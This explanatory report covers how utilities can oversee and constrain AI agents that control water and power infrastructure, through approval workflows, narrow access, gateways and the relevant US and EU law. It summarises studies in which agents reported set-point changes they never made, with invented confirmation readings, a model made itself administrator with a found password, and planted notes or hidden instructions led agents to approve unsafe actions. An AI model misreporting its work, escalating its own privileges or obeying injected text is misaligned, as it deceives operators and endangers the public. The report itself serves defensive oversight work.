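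In a separate example of how to monitor such a system, the agencies give it read-only access to plant data. A simple statistical check flags any prediction far outside the usual range, and staff see the results on the screens they already use. People still decide whether to service the generator. An intruder who took over the whole system could affect the generator only by giving its owner bad advice.

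The demand that false alarms be rare is hard to meet when real faults are also rare. The agencies tell owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a company has 1,000 generators, of which 10 will fail next month. A model catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the 990 healthy machines, or about 50. Only about 15% of the 59 warnings are right. After a few months, many technicians would stop checking the warnings.

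The written assessment mentions only early replacement as a risk, but a missed failure would matter more. If the company keeps up its ordinary inspections, a miss leaves it no worse off than before. But if it cuts inspections because the AI is monitoring the generator, the generator may fail with nobody checking it. The company hopes to save on maintenance, which makes such cuts tempting.

### Why people want a person in the loop

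Much of this advice relies on human approval. The agencies argue that operators supply context, catch errors and stay in practice by making decisions. For example, an operator may know that a crew is working on a water main today when no database shows it. The agencies also hold that people are ultimately responsible for physical safety, whatever tools they use.

Testing cannot replace approval either, because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

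For now, people in the industry mostly agree that a human should stay in the loop. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), a participant from the energy industry "wholeheartedly" supported this, and expected to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. In the next stage, usually called human on the loop, a person supervises and can step in but does not confirm each action.

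Timo Lindfors, who runs the IT company Advania's network business, describes a similar path in ETN's *Tekoäly ei saa vielä päättää teollisuusverkoissa*, a Finnish trade article from November 2026. He wants an AI system to present a plan for undoing a change before making it. He would start the system on tasks whose consequences staff can contain, then loosen its limits as things go well. Lindfors knows of no Finnish plant where AI changes the network without human approval.

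### Where approval fails

Approval is a safeguard only at the moment it is requested. An operator who confirms a pumping schedule at 10 p.m. may see nothing wrong until the tanks are low at 3 a.m. Some events also happen too fast for anyone to request approval, as in the Booz Allen test in which a model got from the outer defences to the control zone in 16 minutes.

Operators may also have to handle requests while responding to alarms. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from an American national laboratory, describes a flood of alarms in a grid control room as 1,000 an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Fallon's *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (2026) reports that operators from four utilities had difficulty managing alarms when PNNL trained them in a simulated control room, and that moving them between desks made this worse. The agencies warn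 that false alarms from an AI system add to operators' workload.

A slower problem is that operators lose skill. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this now applies to AI agents, and that supervising them erodes the skills needed to supervise them. Much of their recent evidence comes from office tasks such as coding and essay writing, and some of it is preliminary. The older finding about automation is better established, and it fits the water operators who have partly forgotten how to run a plant by hand.

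Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on whether people approve requests without looking. In it, 1,053 paid testers supervised a coding agent, and at one point in each session the researchers replaced a routine permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, itself an AI model, blocked 937 of the same commands.

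The testers added little to the automated check. They refused only six commands that it let through, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. Requiring a second human signature, as Lindfors says many critical sites already do, would not have fixed the process either, because two such reviewers working independently would catch about 25%.

Anthropic was using the study to justify a product change, and the testers worked in a practice environment where nothing was at stake for them. The practice setting matters a good deal. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) includes 13 studies of automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's suggestion too readily. Most of the studies that found a strong effect used online workers or unfamiliar tasks. The effect was much weaker or absent where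 experts did something close to their real job.

A control-room operator would probably do better than 13.6%, but nobody knows how much better. Staff also approve things at work without checking them properly. Prison officials in Catalonia agreed 96.8% of the time with a program that predicts reoffending, although only 18% of its positive predictions were right, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. Some of that agreement was surely correct, since the program also identifies people who are unlikely to reoffend.

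There is little direct evidence of how operators in grid control rooms use AI advice. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, designed a test that used heart monitors to measure mental load, but tried it on only one person. They worried about operators trusting AI too little as well as too much, because an operator who rejects good advice in an emergency can also prolong a blackout.

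### Making approval worth something

The simplest improvement is for the agent to request approval less often. If an agent adjusted 12 stations every five minutes and requested approval for each adjustment, the operator would face 144 requests an hour. If it submitted one plan for the night, the operator would have only one request and could read it. According to Anthropic's figures from ordinary use, its users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of plans. This suggests that people read plans more carefully, but plans may also be wrong more often or more a matter of taste.

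Fixed limits can take over the checks that need no judgement. A controller that refuses any target below 60% enforces that limit as reliably in the ninth hour of a shift as in the first. The operator is then left with questions that a rule cannot settle, such as whether tonight's plan makes sense with a storm coming. An AI check like the one Anthropic tested is a weaker substitute for fixed limits in a plant. The tested check missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

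Mitchell and colleagues collect other remedies:

- Operators write down their own decision before they see the AI's, so that its answer does not steer theirs.
- Supervisors plant known errors among the requests and send anyone who misses them for a break or retraining.
- The person who approves should not gain from the result. A manager whose bonus depends on the electricity bill is a poor judge of a cheap pumping schedule.
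- Staff regularly do the job without AI.

Anthropic's researchers planted errors by changing only the text that testers saw, so approving one did not run any command. A utility would have to be equally sure that a fake order to stop six stations could never reach a pump. Tracking how quickly staff approve requests is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and employers could use the records against staff.

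Training may also help. The agencies suggest that staff practise checking an AI's output against other evidence, including vibration sensors and what they can see and hear themselves. PNNL is developing a 12-hour course in critical thinking for grid operators, with exercises in its simulated control room. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at the United States Military Academy were less prone to automation bias than the general public. That is encouraging, though cadets differ from the public in more than their training.

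The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. A control-room screen where "approve" is one click and "reject" opens a form would encourage the same behaviour, but it is easy to fix.

### The pull towards faster control

Operators want AI partly for its speed. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the company that runs most of the Texas grid, stresses that operators must respond quickly and that AI can help them decide faster. The agencies' rules do not prevent this, because the operator still decides.

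California's grid operator, for example, reviews more than 700 new requests a day to take equipment out of service, from power plants and line owners across much of the western United States. The reviews take about 40 hours of staff time for each day of outages. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that AI agents now analyse over 500 of the next day's requests in under eight minutes each night, and that the reviewers see the evidence and make the decisions. Khuhro works for OATI, which built the system, and gives no figure for the staff time it has saved.

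The conflict begins when owners want to remove human approval. Cognizant's *Autonomy After Midnight*, written by a consultant who builds AI for infrastructure companies, reports that clients wanted an assistant a year ago and now ask whether a system can act alone at three in the morning without waking anyone. Cognizant sells such systems, but the demand is plausible because night shifts are expensive and hard to fill. Mistakes also last longest at night. Stored water gives a water utility hours to wake someone, so the case for skipping approval is weaker there than on a power grid.

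The agencies' principles address each owner separately, but problems can also arise between owners. *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*, by the American research institute RAND, describes thousands of simulations in which a growing number of grid operators used AI. Performance eventually declined because operators without AI struggled to interpret the unexpected moves of those that had it. Human approval at one company would not necessarily reveal such a problem.

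### How the industry received the advice

Security companies published most of the reactions. Marcus Fowler, head of Darktrace's American government business, praised the emphasis on detecting unusual behaviour, according to SecureWorld's *NSA, CISA Guidance Demands a Secure-by-Design Approach for AI in OT*. Darktrace sells that kind of detection and contributed to the guidance. Rob Demain, chief executive of the British security provider e2e-assure, told Industrial News in *CISA sets AI red lines for OT* that companies are far from able to secure AI in their offices, "let alone OT". He added that few plants use AI widely yet, which gives companies some time.

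The specialist Maesschalck, quoted in *AI creates new security risks for OT networks, warns NSA*, thought AI projects would fail in plants that had not first fixed older problems, such as lacking a list of their equipment. The same article suggests that engineers can cite the principles when they resist a rushed project. This requires an engineer with the standing to object. According to Utility Dive, many infrastructure providers, especially in the water sector, have very small security budgets and no dedicated security staff, so there may be nobody to object when a manager wants the newest technology.

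## Giving an agent only the access it needs

Operators who approve an agent's actions miss things, especially late in a shift, so a utility also needs limits that don't depend on their attention. The natural place to set them is the agent's own access. On 29 April 2026, CISA, the FBI and the US Departments of War, Energy and State published *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, which covers access to plant equipment. In May, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommended access rules for AI agents in general. Neither document describes an agent that controls pumps, so a water utility has to combine them.

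### Access rules for agents

ASD's ACSC wants each agent to have its own identity, proved by a cryptographic key or certificate that no other agent holds. The organisation running the agents keeps a registry of permitted agents and the roles they may take, and its systems refuse any agent or key that is not listed. Staff regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running, because a trial agent that somebody forgot to shut down could otherwise keep its access for years.

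Systems should check permission at every request, because a decision made at start-up becomes outdated. The agencies describe a fictional company whose agent sorts customer support tickets. The company adds a scheduling component from another supplier and gives it broad access without a thorough review. An attacker takes over the component, and the agent keeps relying on permission decisions it stored earlier. The attacker can then tamper with customer accounts and move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

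Access should also be short-lived. For high-impact actions, the agencies recommend just-in-time credentials, which are issued for one job and expire when it is done. An agent that changes a pumping schedule once an evening might need its credential for 15 minutes, about 1% of the day. A thief who copies that credential can't use it the next morning, but a thief who controls the computer the agent runs on can request a new credential in the agent's name.

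The agencies suggest separate roles called Reader, Orchestrator and Actuator. In a waterworks, the Reader could collect tank levels, electricity prices and service reports, the Orchestrator could draft a plan, and the Actuator could send the change to the plant. Separating the roles helps against prompt injection if the Actuator accepts only a station number and a target level. An instruction hidden in a service report might still distort the plan, but it could affect the plant only through those two values.

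No agent should be able to change its own privileges. In Anthropic's hacking tests, one Claude model used a password it had found to make itself an administrator. Agents should pass privileges to other agents only with an expiry time and a record of who granted what. The agencies also want agents to have no write access to logs, and want designers or operators to decide which actions need human approval.

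### Why plants need their own version

These rules are part of zero trust, an approach that checks the identity and context of every request and trusts none because of where on the network it comes from. An office server can usually check the requests it receives, but many PLCs have no way to verify the sender. CISA and its partners therefore call the wholesale use of office methods in plants "neither reasonable nor feasible".

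In *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran three AI agents that controlled household lights and switches through a message broker, a program that passes messages between devices. When the agents behaved normally, all 100 audited commands carried complete records of who had sent them and when. But the broker didn't check senders' identities. When the researchers sent it messages with no sender, messages with a false sender and repeats of old messages, it accepted them all. Complete logs from normal operation are therefore no evidence that an intruder couldn't forge an entry.

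For plants, CISA and its partners recommend putting access checks in front of old devices. Remote users can connect through a jump host, a hardened computer that is the only way in and requires a second proof of identity. A gateway can wrap an old protocol in a secure tunnel, so that the checking happens outside the controller. But the controller still checks nothing, so someone using a forgotten modem or a contractor's laptop on the same network segment would bypass the gateway.

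Checks also take time. In the household test, about 117 milliseconds passed between an agent's command and confirmation that the device had changed. Zhan and colleagues put the movement of a motorised valve at one to two seconds, long enough for a monitor to intervene, and that of a solid-state relay at under 5 milliseconds, which is too short. In a pumping station, the check can apply to new set points, where a one-second delay hardly matters. The PLC's own loop should keep running without waiting for approval.

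Three other adaptations matter for an agent:

- The agencies rank signing messages above encrypting them. A signature proves who sent a message and that nobody altered it. If a certificate expires, signed but readable messages can keep flowing, whereas full encryption might halt the plant.
- Staff need emergency accounts that bypass the normal checks, with short lifespans and strict auditing. An agent has no reason to hold one.
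- The plant's identity system should be separate from the office's, with no direct trust between them. An intruder who takes over the office system then cannot create a new pump agent.

The guide also describes setting read and write permissions for individual data points in a controller, so that a utility can let an agent read a tank's level but not stop its pump.

### The pump agent with narrower access

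At the fictional utility, one key for all 12 pumping stations let an agent stop every pump. The new agent can read data from all 12 stations but may request changes at only one, say Station 4. It gets its readings from a copy of the historian outside the control network. For the other 11 stations, it can recommend a target level, which an operator enters.

Requests for Station 4 go to a gateway on which the agent has no account. Only engineers can change the gateway's rules, through the plant's usual procedure for changes. The figures below are as fictional as the earlier ones. The gateway passes on a request only if:

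- the agent's certificate is on the registry for Station 4;
- the credential is less than 15 minutes old;
- the new target level is between 60% and 90% of the tank;
- the target moves by no more than 5 percentage points an hour.

The gateway cannot pass on a stop command. The agent needs three hours to lower the target from 75% to 60%, which gives staff some time to notice.

The last layer is a float switch in each tank, wired directly to the pump's starter, bypassing the gateway and the PLC. It starts the pump when the level falls to 40%. A tank containing 900 cubic metres of water and losing 150 an hour reaches 40% of its capacity, or 480 cubic metres, after (900 − 480) ÷ 150 = 2.8 hours. With these switches, every pump in the original fault would have restarted at that point and no district would have lost water.

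The float switch should also raise an alarm. At 40%, the tank still holds 3.2 hours of supply, so if some pumps failed to start, the repair crew could reach four of them before the tanks emptied. A pump that starts by itself can injure someone, so a technician's lock on the motor and the station's pressure switch both have to override the float switch. Someone also has to test the float switch, as Richmond's failed valve batteries showed.

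| Failure | What catches it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tries to stop all 12 pumps | Gateway has no such command and refuses the other stations | Nothing by this route |
| Thief copies the agent's credential | Expiry after 15 minutes | Thief acts in time, or controls the agent's computer |
| Agent requests a 20% target | Permitted range | Nothing by this route |
| Agent requests 60% on the wrong night | Nothing | Tank holds 4.8 hours of water, compared with 7.2 at a 90% target |
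| Level sensor sticks at 75% | Float switch | Tank drains to 40% before anyone knows |
| Intruder takes over the gateway | Float switch, for low levels only | Overfilling, worn motors, false readings |

The 60% target is harmful only if a main bursts or a large fire breaks out, and a fixed range can't account for either event in advance. An operator who knows about the storm or the fire might catch the problem, but the gateway doesn't have that information.

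False sensor data defeats the agent, the gateway and the PLC because they all use the same reading. If the sensor reports 75% while the tank drains, the PLC does not start the pump, and the agent's requests pass the gateway's checks. The float still works because it measures the level separately.

A compromised gateway is the worst of these failures. The intruder can bypass the agent and send anything the gateway's connections allow, as in Booz Allen's test factory. The utility should therefore give this gateway write access at Station 4 only, and fit a high-level cut-out so that an intruder cannot overfill the tank.

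### Fixed limits on a working plant

The closest real counterpart to this gateway is at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let language models adjust a plant that supplies very dry air to a test chamber, using commercial equipment controlled by a PLC. Every command passed through ordinary code that checked whether the run allowed that set point and whether the value was in range. The code also blocked the command if a person had recently changed something, and it limited the size of each step, the total change and the time between changes. Then it wrote the value, read it back and recorded the command.

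The researchers gave the agents a goal, such as raising the chamber's temperature by 0.6 degrees. They did not tell the agents which set point they could use or what its limits were, so the agents learned these from refusals. In 14 runs, the agents sent 61 commands to the layer, which refused 25. Of the refused commands, 15 named a set point that the run did not allow, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. No set point changed except through the layer, and the agents still reached the target range in 12 of the 14 runs.

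The agents' own accounts were much less reliable. In at least four runs, they reported changes they had never made. One agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes while reporting five changes, four of them with invented confirmation readings. It twice saw that the set point had not moved and blamed the plant. A control room that relied on the agent's messages would have been badly misinformed, so Joo and Kim argue that the layer's log should be the record of what happened.

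This test covered one plant, with a handful of runs and no attacker, and the layer could not judge whether a permitted change was wise. But its design is simple, and other groups have developed similar ones. *APEXA* (2026) describes a system for a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays for research. Its server runs five fixed checks, including limits on speed and travel, before any motor moves. The checks work the same way whichever of four language models sends the commands. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) takes the same approach to an assistant for power-grid control rooms. The model may choose only from a list of approved tools, and ordinary software does all the calculations and makes any change to the system's state.

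### When the right answer depends on the plant

Some commands are safe only under certain conditions. Stopping a pump is harmless when the tank is full but harmful when it is nearly empty, so a gateway that checks only the wording of a command cannot determine whether it is safe.

In *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) tested whether models could judge the safety of 15 commands for industrial machines. They paired each command with one machine state in which it was safe and one in which it was not. For example, "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" is safe when a protective light beam is clear, but not when someone is blocking it. A model got credit for a command only if it judged both cases correctly.

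Without the machine's state, none of four language models could reliably tell the cases apart, even when given the safety rules. One model allowed everything and another refused everything. With the state added, the models scored 13, 11, 4 and 0 out of 15. A simple program that applied the rules to the state got all 15 right, as expected, since the same rules defined the correct answers. The models were small ones that anyone can download, and the strongest current models would probably score higher when given the state, but a stronger model wouldn't solve the problem of not receiving it.

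Taukoor and colleagues conclude that the final check needs the applicable rules and trusted, current readings, and that the plant should keep its independent interlocks. They wrote most of the test themselves and ran nothing on a machine.

*ADMITBench* (2026), which Vyas and Mercangöz wrote with two colleagues after their heater experiment, is a framework for judging an AI system's proposed action separately from its diagnosis. A proposal passes only if it rests on valid evidence, falls within the agent's authority, follows procedure and is physically adequate. The release covers only two plant descriptions from the same project, and its developers say it does not show readiness for real use.

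### Trying the action on a model first

A gateway can also simulate a proposed action and refuse it if the predicted result is unsafe. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) tried this on a small standard test grid with 14 connection points. In 500 simulated attacks, a script standing in for a hijacked AI agent proposed 421 unsafe actions, such as disconnecting a power line when that would overload another.

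| Check before release | Unsafe actions released, out of 421 |
|---|---|
| None | 421 |
| Command has the right format | 421 |
| Filter for suspicious wording | 210 |
| Simulation of the result | 0 |

The check got a perfect score because Rafy used the same grid model to decide which actions were unsafe and to block them, so the result shows only that the program applied its rules correctly. When the real grid differed from the model, the check let some unsafe actions through. It accepted 5.6% of them when the measured loads had errors of up to 20%, and 30% when the power lines could carry 20% less than the model assumed.

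A waterworks has the same weakness if its model assumes that a worn pump still moves as much water as it did when new. Many plants have incomplete or outdated records, so the quality of those records may matter more than the choice of AI model.

In *Neuro-Agentic Control*, Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues (2026) altered recorded data from a water treatment testbed to make a tank's level rise, as an attack might. When a forecasting model predicted an overflow, a language model proposed three ways of draining the tank. The software estimated the effect of each and chose the one with the lowest predicted peak water level.

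In 15 trials, the forecast indicated that action was needed eight times. The chosen action kept the predicted level below the critical mark in five of those cases and failed in three. This kind of filter can reject bad proposals, but it can't supply a good one if the agent hasn't proposed any. Each decision took between 1.5 and 2.5 seconds, which is fast enough for a tank. The predicted levels came from a straight-line calculation that left out effects such as changes in inflow, and no water was moved during the trials.

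### A check that shares the agent's mistakes

A simulation also gives wrong results when someone feeds it false readings. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) studied this in a simulated local power network with 26 solar installations. In each case, a group of installations sent requests to export more power, which could push the voltage above its limit. An attacker who controlled the installations' data made the voltage look lower than it was. The check on these requests had few other measurements to compare with the false ones, so its standard test for bad data rarely detected them.

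The simulation-based check approved 95% of the unsafe requests. Xia then added readings from customers' electricity meters, which reached the check by a route the attacker did not control, and the approval rate fell to 3.1%. Attackers who tailored their false data to the improved check got 20% of the unsafe requests approved. All 1,654 test requests were deliberately close to the limit, so these rates would not apply to an ordinary day.

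The improved check also refused 22% of the safe requests. Every one of them was within 1% of the limit, where a cautious operator might refuse too.

Xia also used Claude models as the agent. They often checked the readings against the meters without being told to, but a planted note or an error in the network's records led them to approve unsafe requests. A compulsory check outside the agent blocked nearly all of these requests. The agencies' suggestion that several agents approve actions of moderate risk therefore calls for caution, because agents that read the same false data will probably agree.

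At the waterworks, a pressure gauge at the foot of the tank would do the job of the customers' meters, since it indicates the depth of the water above it. The gauge should have its own connection to the gateway, which could then refuse any change while the gauge and the ordinary sensor gave conflicting readings.

None of this protects against an intruder who controls the check itself. Rafy's guarantee assumes that the checking program, its data and its rules are all sound. In *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems*, Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026) let language models propose security measures from a fixed list of ten, while ordinary software makes the final choice. They explicitly exclude tampering with that software from the attacks they consider. That is reasonable for a research paper, but a utility has to guard against such tampering, so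 it still needs the float switch.

### Where the official documents do not meet

ASD's ACSC and its partners say their guidance on AI agents concerns IT environments, and they refer readers to the December 2025 principles for governance in plants. The zero trust guide covers plant access in detail but does not discuss AI. In that guide, "agent" refers to monitoring software installed on a computer.

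The agent rules therefore need some interpretation in a plant. The agencies want an agent to give fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged action, but an old PLC cannot check it, so the gateway has to. They also want agents to stop and ask a person when uncertain. In a waterworks, the agent has to stop sending requests without stopping the pumps.

Neither document specifies how fast an agent may move a set point or how many minutes a credential should last. Read strictly, the agencies' rule that agents should do only low-risk tasks could bar them from changing anything at a pumping station. If the utility thinks the agent's narrow range makes the task low-risk, it should write down why before the agent starts work, while it can still easily decide not to use the agent.

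### What narrow access costs

Old equipment is the largest expense. CISA and its partners advise owners to buy devices with built-in identity checks and logging as the old ones wear out, a process that could take more than a decade. Until then, the utility has to buy gateways and keep them patched. One central gateway for all 12 stations would be cheaper than 12 separate ones, but an intruder who took it over could reach every pump. Giving the agent write access at only one station avoids much of this expense, since the other 11 need no gateway for it. Some newer devices already support secure protocols, but owners have switched them off to simplify installation.

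Limiting an agent's access takes staff time, which can be hard to find. The agencies want owners to list every device, but warn that plant-wide tools for this may be too expensive, in which case owners should start with the most important parts of the network. Changes to access rules should also go through engineering, safety, operations and maintenance reviews, and in a small town one person may do all four. A utility that lacks the staff or money for this can give its agent read-only access, which removes the need for most controls on write access and still lets the agent produce forecasts and draft schedules.

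Pressure to widen an agent's access begins once it is running. At the Korean plant, 11 of the 25 refused commands concerned the temperature set point for chilled water, which should be adjusted together with the air temperature, according to the plant's own notes. An engineer who saw those refusals might well think it reasonable to add that set point to the agent's permissions, and then the next one in the notes. Long delays in granting access cause a similar problem, because staff may set up unofficial connections to get their work done.

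A utility can reduce refusals by telling the agent its limits in advance, which the Korean researchers deliberately did not do. It can also review refused requests once a month as proposals to change the plant, and set an expiry date on any extra access it grants. Some refusals will show that the agent needs more access. But the researchers' agents reached their target in 12 of 14 runs with the limits in place, so a refused command is weak evidence that the limit is wrong.

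## What the law requires of operators

The access limits described so far are advice, and a utility that ignores them may break no law. As of December 2026, a utility that gives an AI agent a credential to its controls has legal duties that depend on its sector, its country and often its size. In the United States, a company that runs a large control centre for the power grid has to justify and document the agent's access, while a town whose agent runs the water pumps has almost no cybersecurity rules to follow.

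### The American power grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. A violation can cost a company more than $1 million a day. NERC's critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards classify control systems as high, medium or low impact according to the harm their loss could do to the grid. Large control centres are rated high or medium impact, as are the main controls of many power stations of 1,500 megawatts or more.

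The standards treat a computer as part of the control system if its failure or misuse could affect grid equipment within 15 minutes. An agent that can open breakers meets that test, so the machine it runs on needs the same protection as the control system. The test does not cover an agent that drafts next week's maintenance plan, so the law treats agents that act on the grid differently from those that only advise.

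For high- and medium-impact systems, the owner has to:

- authorise access according to need, and check at least every 15 months that each account's privileges are still necessary (CIP-004);
- put the system behind an electronic perimeter, record a reason for every permitted connection and block all others (CIP-005);
- approve and document changes to software and settings (CIP-010);
- assess the security risks of suppliers when buying equipment and services (CIP-013).

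An owner would struggle to justify one key for the whole network under CIP-004, although the standard lets the owner decide what is necessary. Other requirements fit an agent badly because NERC wrote them for people. CIP-004's background checks and training make sense only for the staff who manage the agent. CIP-005 requires anyone who connects remotely to go through an intermediate computer and give a second proof of identity. Because it defines this kind of access as access by a person, an owner could argue that it doesn't cover an agent's program-to-program connection and leave out both protections.

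NERC (2026) found in its own review that most of the operational technology behind generation, transmission and balancing now lies outside the medium- and high-impact classes, so it faces lighter requirements. The main requirement for owners of low-impact sites is to allow only necessary connections. Since 1 April 2026 (ReliabilityFirst, *CMEP Monthly Update Letter March 2026*, 2026), a newer version of CIP-003 has also required them to be able to tell when a vendor is connected remotely, cut the vendor off and detect malicious traffic. These newer requirements cover an agent run by a vendor, but the owner's own agent falls only under the general rule on connections. The standards don't cover most local distribution networks, which deliver power to homes and are regulated by the states.

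Neither FERC nor NERC has issued binding rules on AI in real-time operations. FERC approved 11 modified CIP standards in March in *Order No. 919; Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), but they concern virtualisation, which means running several simulated computers on one machine. According to Schlottmann, in *Integrating AI into Compliance Programs*, NERC told the Energy Department that AI can support grid operations and said it would monitor the risks.

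### American water

The water sector has no equivalent of NERC. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to require states, through a memorandum, to check the cybersecurity of plant controls during sanitary surveys, the regular inspections of waterworks. It argued that existing law already required this. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two water associations joined them. A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October. One of the associations, AWWA, had objected that the EPA skipped the formal rulemaking process and that sanitary inspectors are not cybersecurity experts. Both objections were reasonable, but nothing binding replaced the memorandum.

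America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires drinking water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks every five years, including the security of their automated systems, and to certify to the EPA that they have done so. It does not require them to fix the problems they find. It also does not cover towns as small as Braham, Minnesota, or separate wastewater utilities. The EPA reported in a 2024 alert that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating the law.

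This requires little of the fictional utility with 12 pumping stations. Its customers use 150 × 12 × 24 = 43,200 cubic metres a day, enough for 144,000 people at 300 litres per person, businesses included. A system of that size had to certify its latest assessment by the end of March 2025 and must certify the next one in 2030. If the utility gave an agent control of all 12 stations today, more than three years could pass before federal law required it to reassess the risk.

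US drinking water rules require a utility to warn customers within 24 hours of an emergency that could make the water unsafe, whatever the cause. This duty would apply if an AI agent stopped the pumps and created such an emergency. The warning might tell people to boil their water, but it would not have to mention the agent.

### Pipelines, railways and traffic lights

The American rules closest to the advice on agents come from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). After a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline in 2021, TSA issued security directives for the most important pipelines, and later similar ones for railways. The directives require operators to separate plant networks from office networks, so that a problem in one does not stop the other. Operators must also manage access "based on the principles of least privilege and separation of duties" and limit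 shared accounts to critical needs. A pipeline company that gave its scheduling agent access to every pump would have to explain how that access fits the plan it submitted to TSA.

The directives expire unless TSA renews them, which it did repeatedly through 2025. In November 2024 it proposed permanent rules for pipelines, railways and some bus companies.

No comparable federal rule covers city traffic signals. Pittsburgh's Surtrac program can change the lights without anyone's approval, and the federal government does not specify how the city must protect the program's credential.

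### Must an operator report its agent's mistake?

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 so that the government could see attacks across all sectors. The act would require operators to report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours, but only once CISA's rule takes effect. CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, where it remained on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

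Even then, an agent's own error would probably not count as an incident, because the definition covers events that jeopardise a system or its information "without lawful authority", and the utility has authorised the agent. Under CISA's 2024 proposal, a contractor who accidentally misconfigures a customer's equipment while doing the work it was hired for would not trigger a report. A utility whose pump agent stops 12 pumps because it misread its task is in much the same position. But the duty would apply if the agent stopped them because an outsider hid an instruction in a service report, since somebody without authority would have caused the stoppage.

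At the time, the utility may not know which of the two happened. The 72-hour reporting period starts only when it "reasonably believes" an incident has occurred, so a utility with poor logs might never have to report. TSA's directives handle this better. They have a similar phrase about lawful authority, but they also cover events that the operator is still investigating and cannot yet call malicious or benign. A pipeline operator with an unexplained stoppage therefore has to report it within 24 hours.

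The Energy Department requires electric utilities to report large outages whatever the cause, such as a loss of service to more than 50,000 customers for an hour. It would therefore learn of a blackout caused by an AI agent, but not necessarily of the agent's role. The CIP standards, by contrast, require reports only of malicious acts and suspicious events.

### The European Union

The EU's main cybersecurity law for infrastructure is the NIS2 directive. It generally covers energy, transport, drinking water and wastewater organisations with at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in annual turnover. It also covers some road authorities that control traffic. Operators must take measures proportionate to the risk, including access control, supply-chain security and plans to keep the service running. Senior managers have to approve the measures and can be liable for breaches. The most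 important operators face fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

NIS2 does not mention write access or set points. A regulator would have to argue that giving an agent a key to 12 stations was a disproportionate risk when the agent schedules only one, and the agencies' published advice would support that argument. The details and strictness of enforcement also vary by country, because the directive works through national laws and many member states missed the October 2024 deadline for passing them.

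Under the EU's NIS2 Directive, any event that compromises a service provided through computer networks can qualify as an incident, even if no intruder is involved. If the disruption is severe, the operator must give an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. The early warning must state whether the operator suspects a malicious act, which would be unnecessary if only attacks counted. In the worked example, seven districts lost their water after a delayed response to the agent's mistake. A European utility would have to report that, but an American one probably would not, even under the proposed CIRCIA rule.

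The high-risk class in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, includes AI systems intended as safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

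From that date, the company that supplies a high-risk system must manage its risks, build in logging and human oversight, and make it resistant to attack. The utility that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it, follow the supplier's instructions and keep the logs for at least six months. A utility that itself connects a general-purpose language model to its pumps may count as the supplier and take on the supplier's heavier duties.

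Whether a pump-scheduling agent is a "safety component" is open to argument. The Act as passed in 2024 includes components whose failure endangers people or property, which could describe an agent able to cut off a hospital's water. But the Act's preamble describes safety components as equipment that protects infrastructure but is not needed for it to function, and gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. A utility could argue that its agent only saves electricity, in which case the pressure monitor would be high-risk but the agent running the pumps would not.

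Under the Act's transitional rule, a high-risk system on the market before the duties begin has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by a later fixed deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendment clarified the scope of this grace period. Suppliers therefore have some reason to put their agents on the market before December 2027, but language-model products change so often that many may lose the exemption anyway.

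Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of connected products, including software, have had to report serious security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting, with an early warning due within 24 hours, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Since 30 September, Italy has had criminal penalties for missing safeguards or human oversight in high-risk AI systems, although the EU duties they are based on start only next year.

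### The United Kingdom

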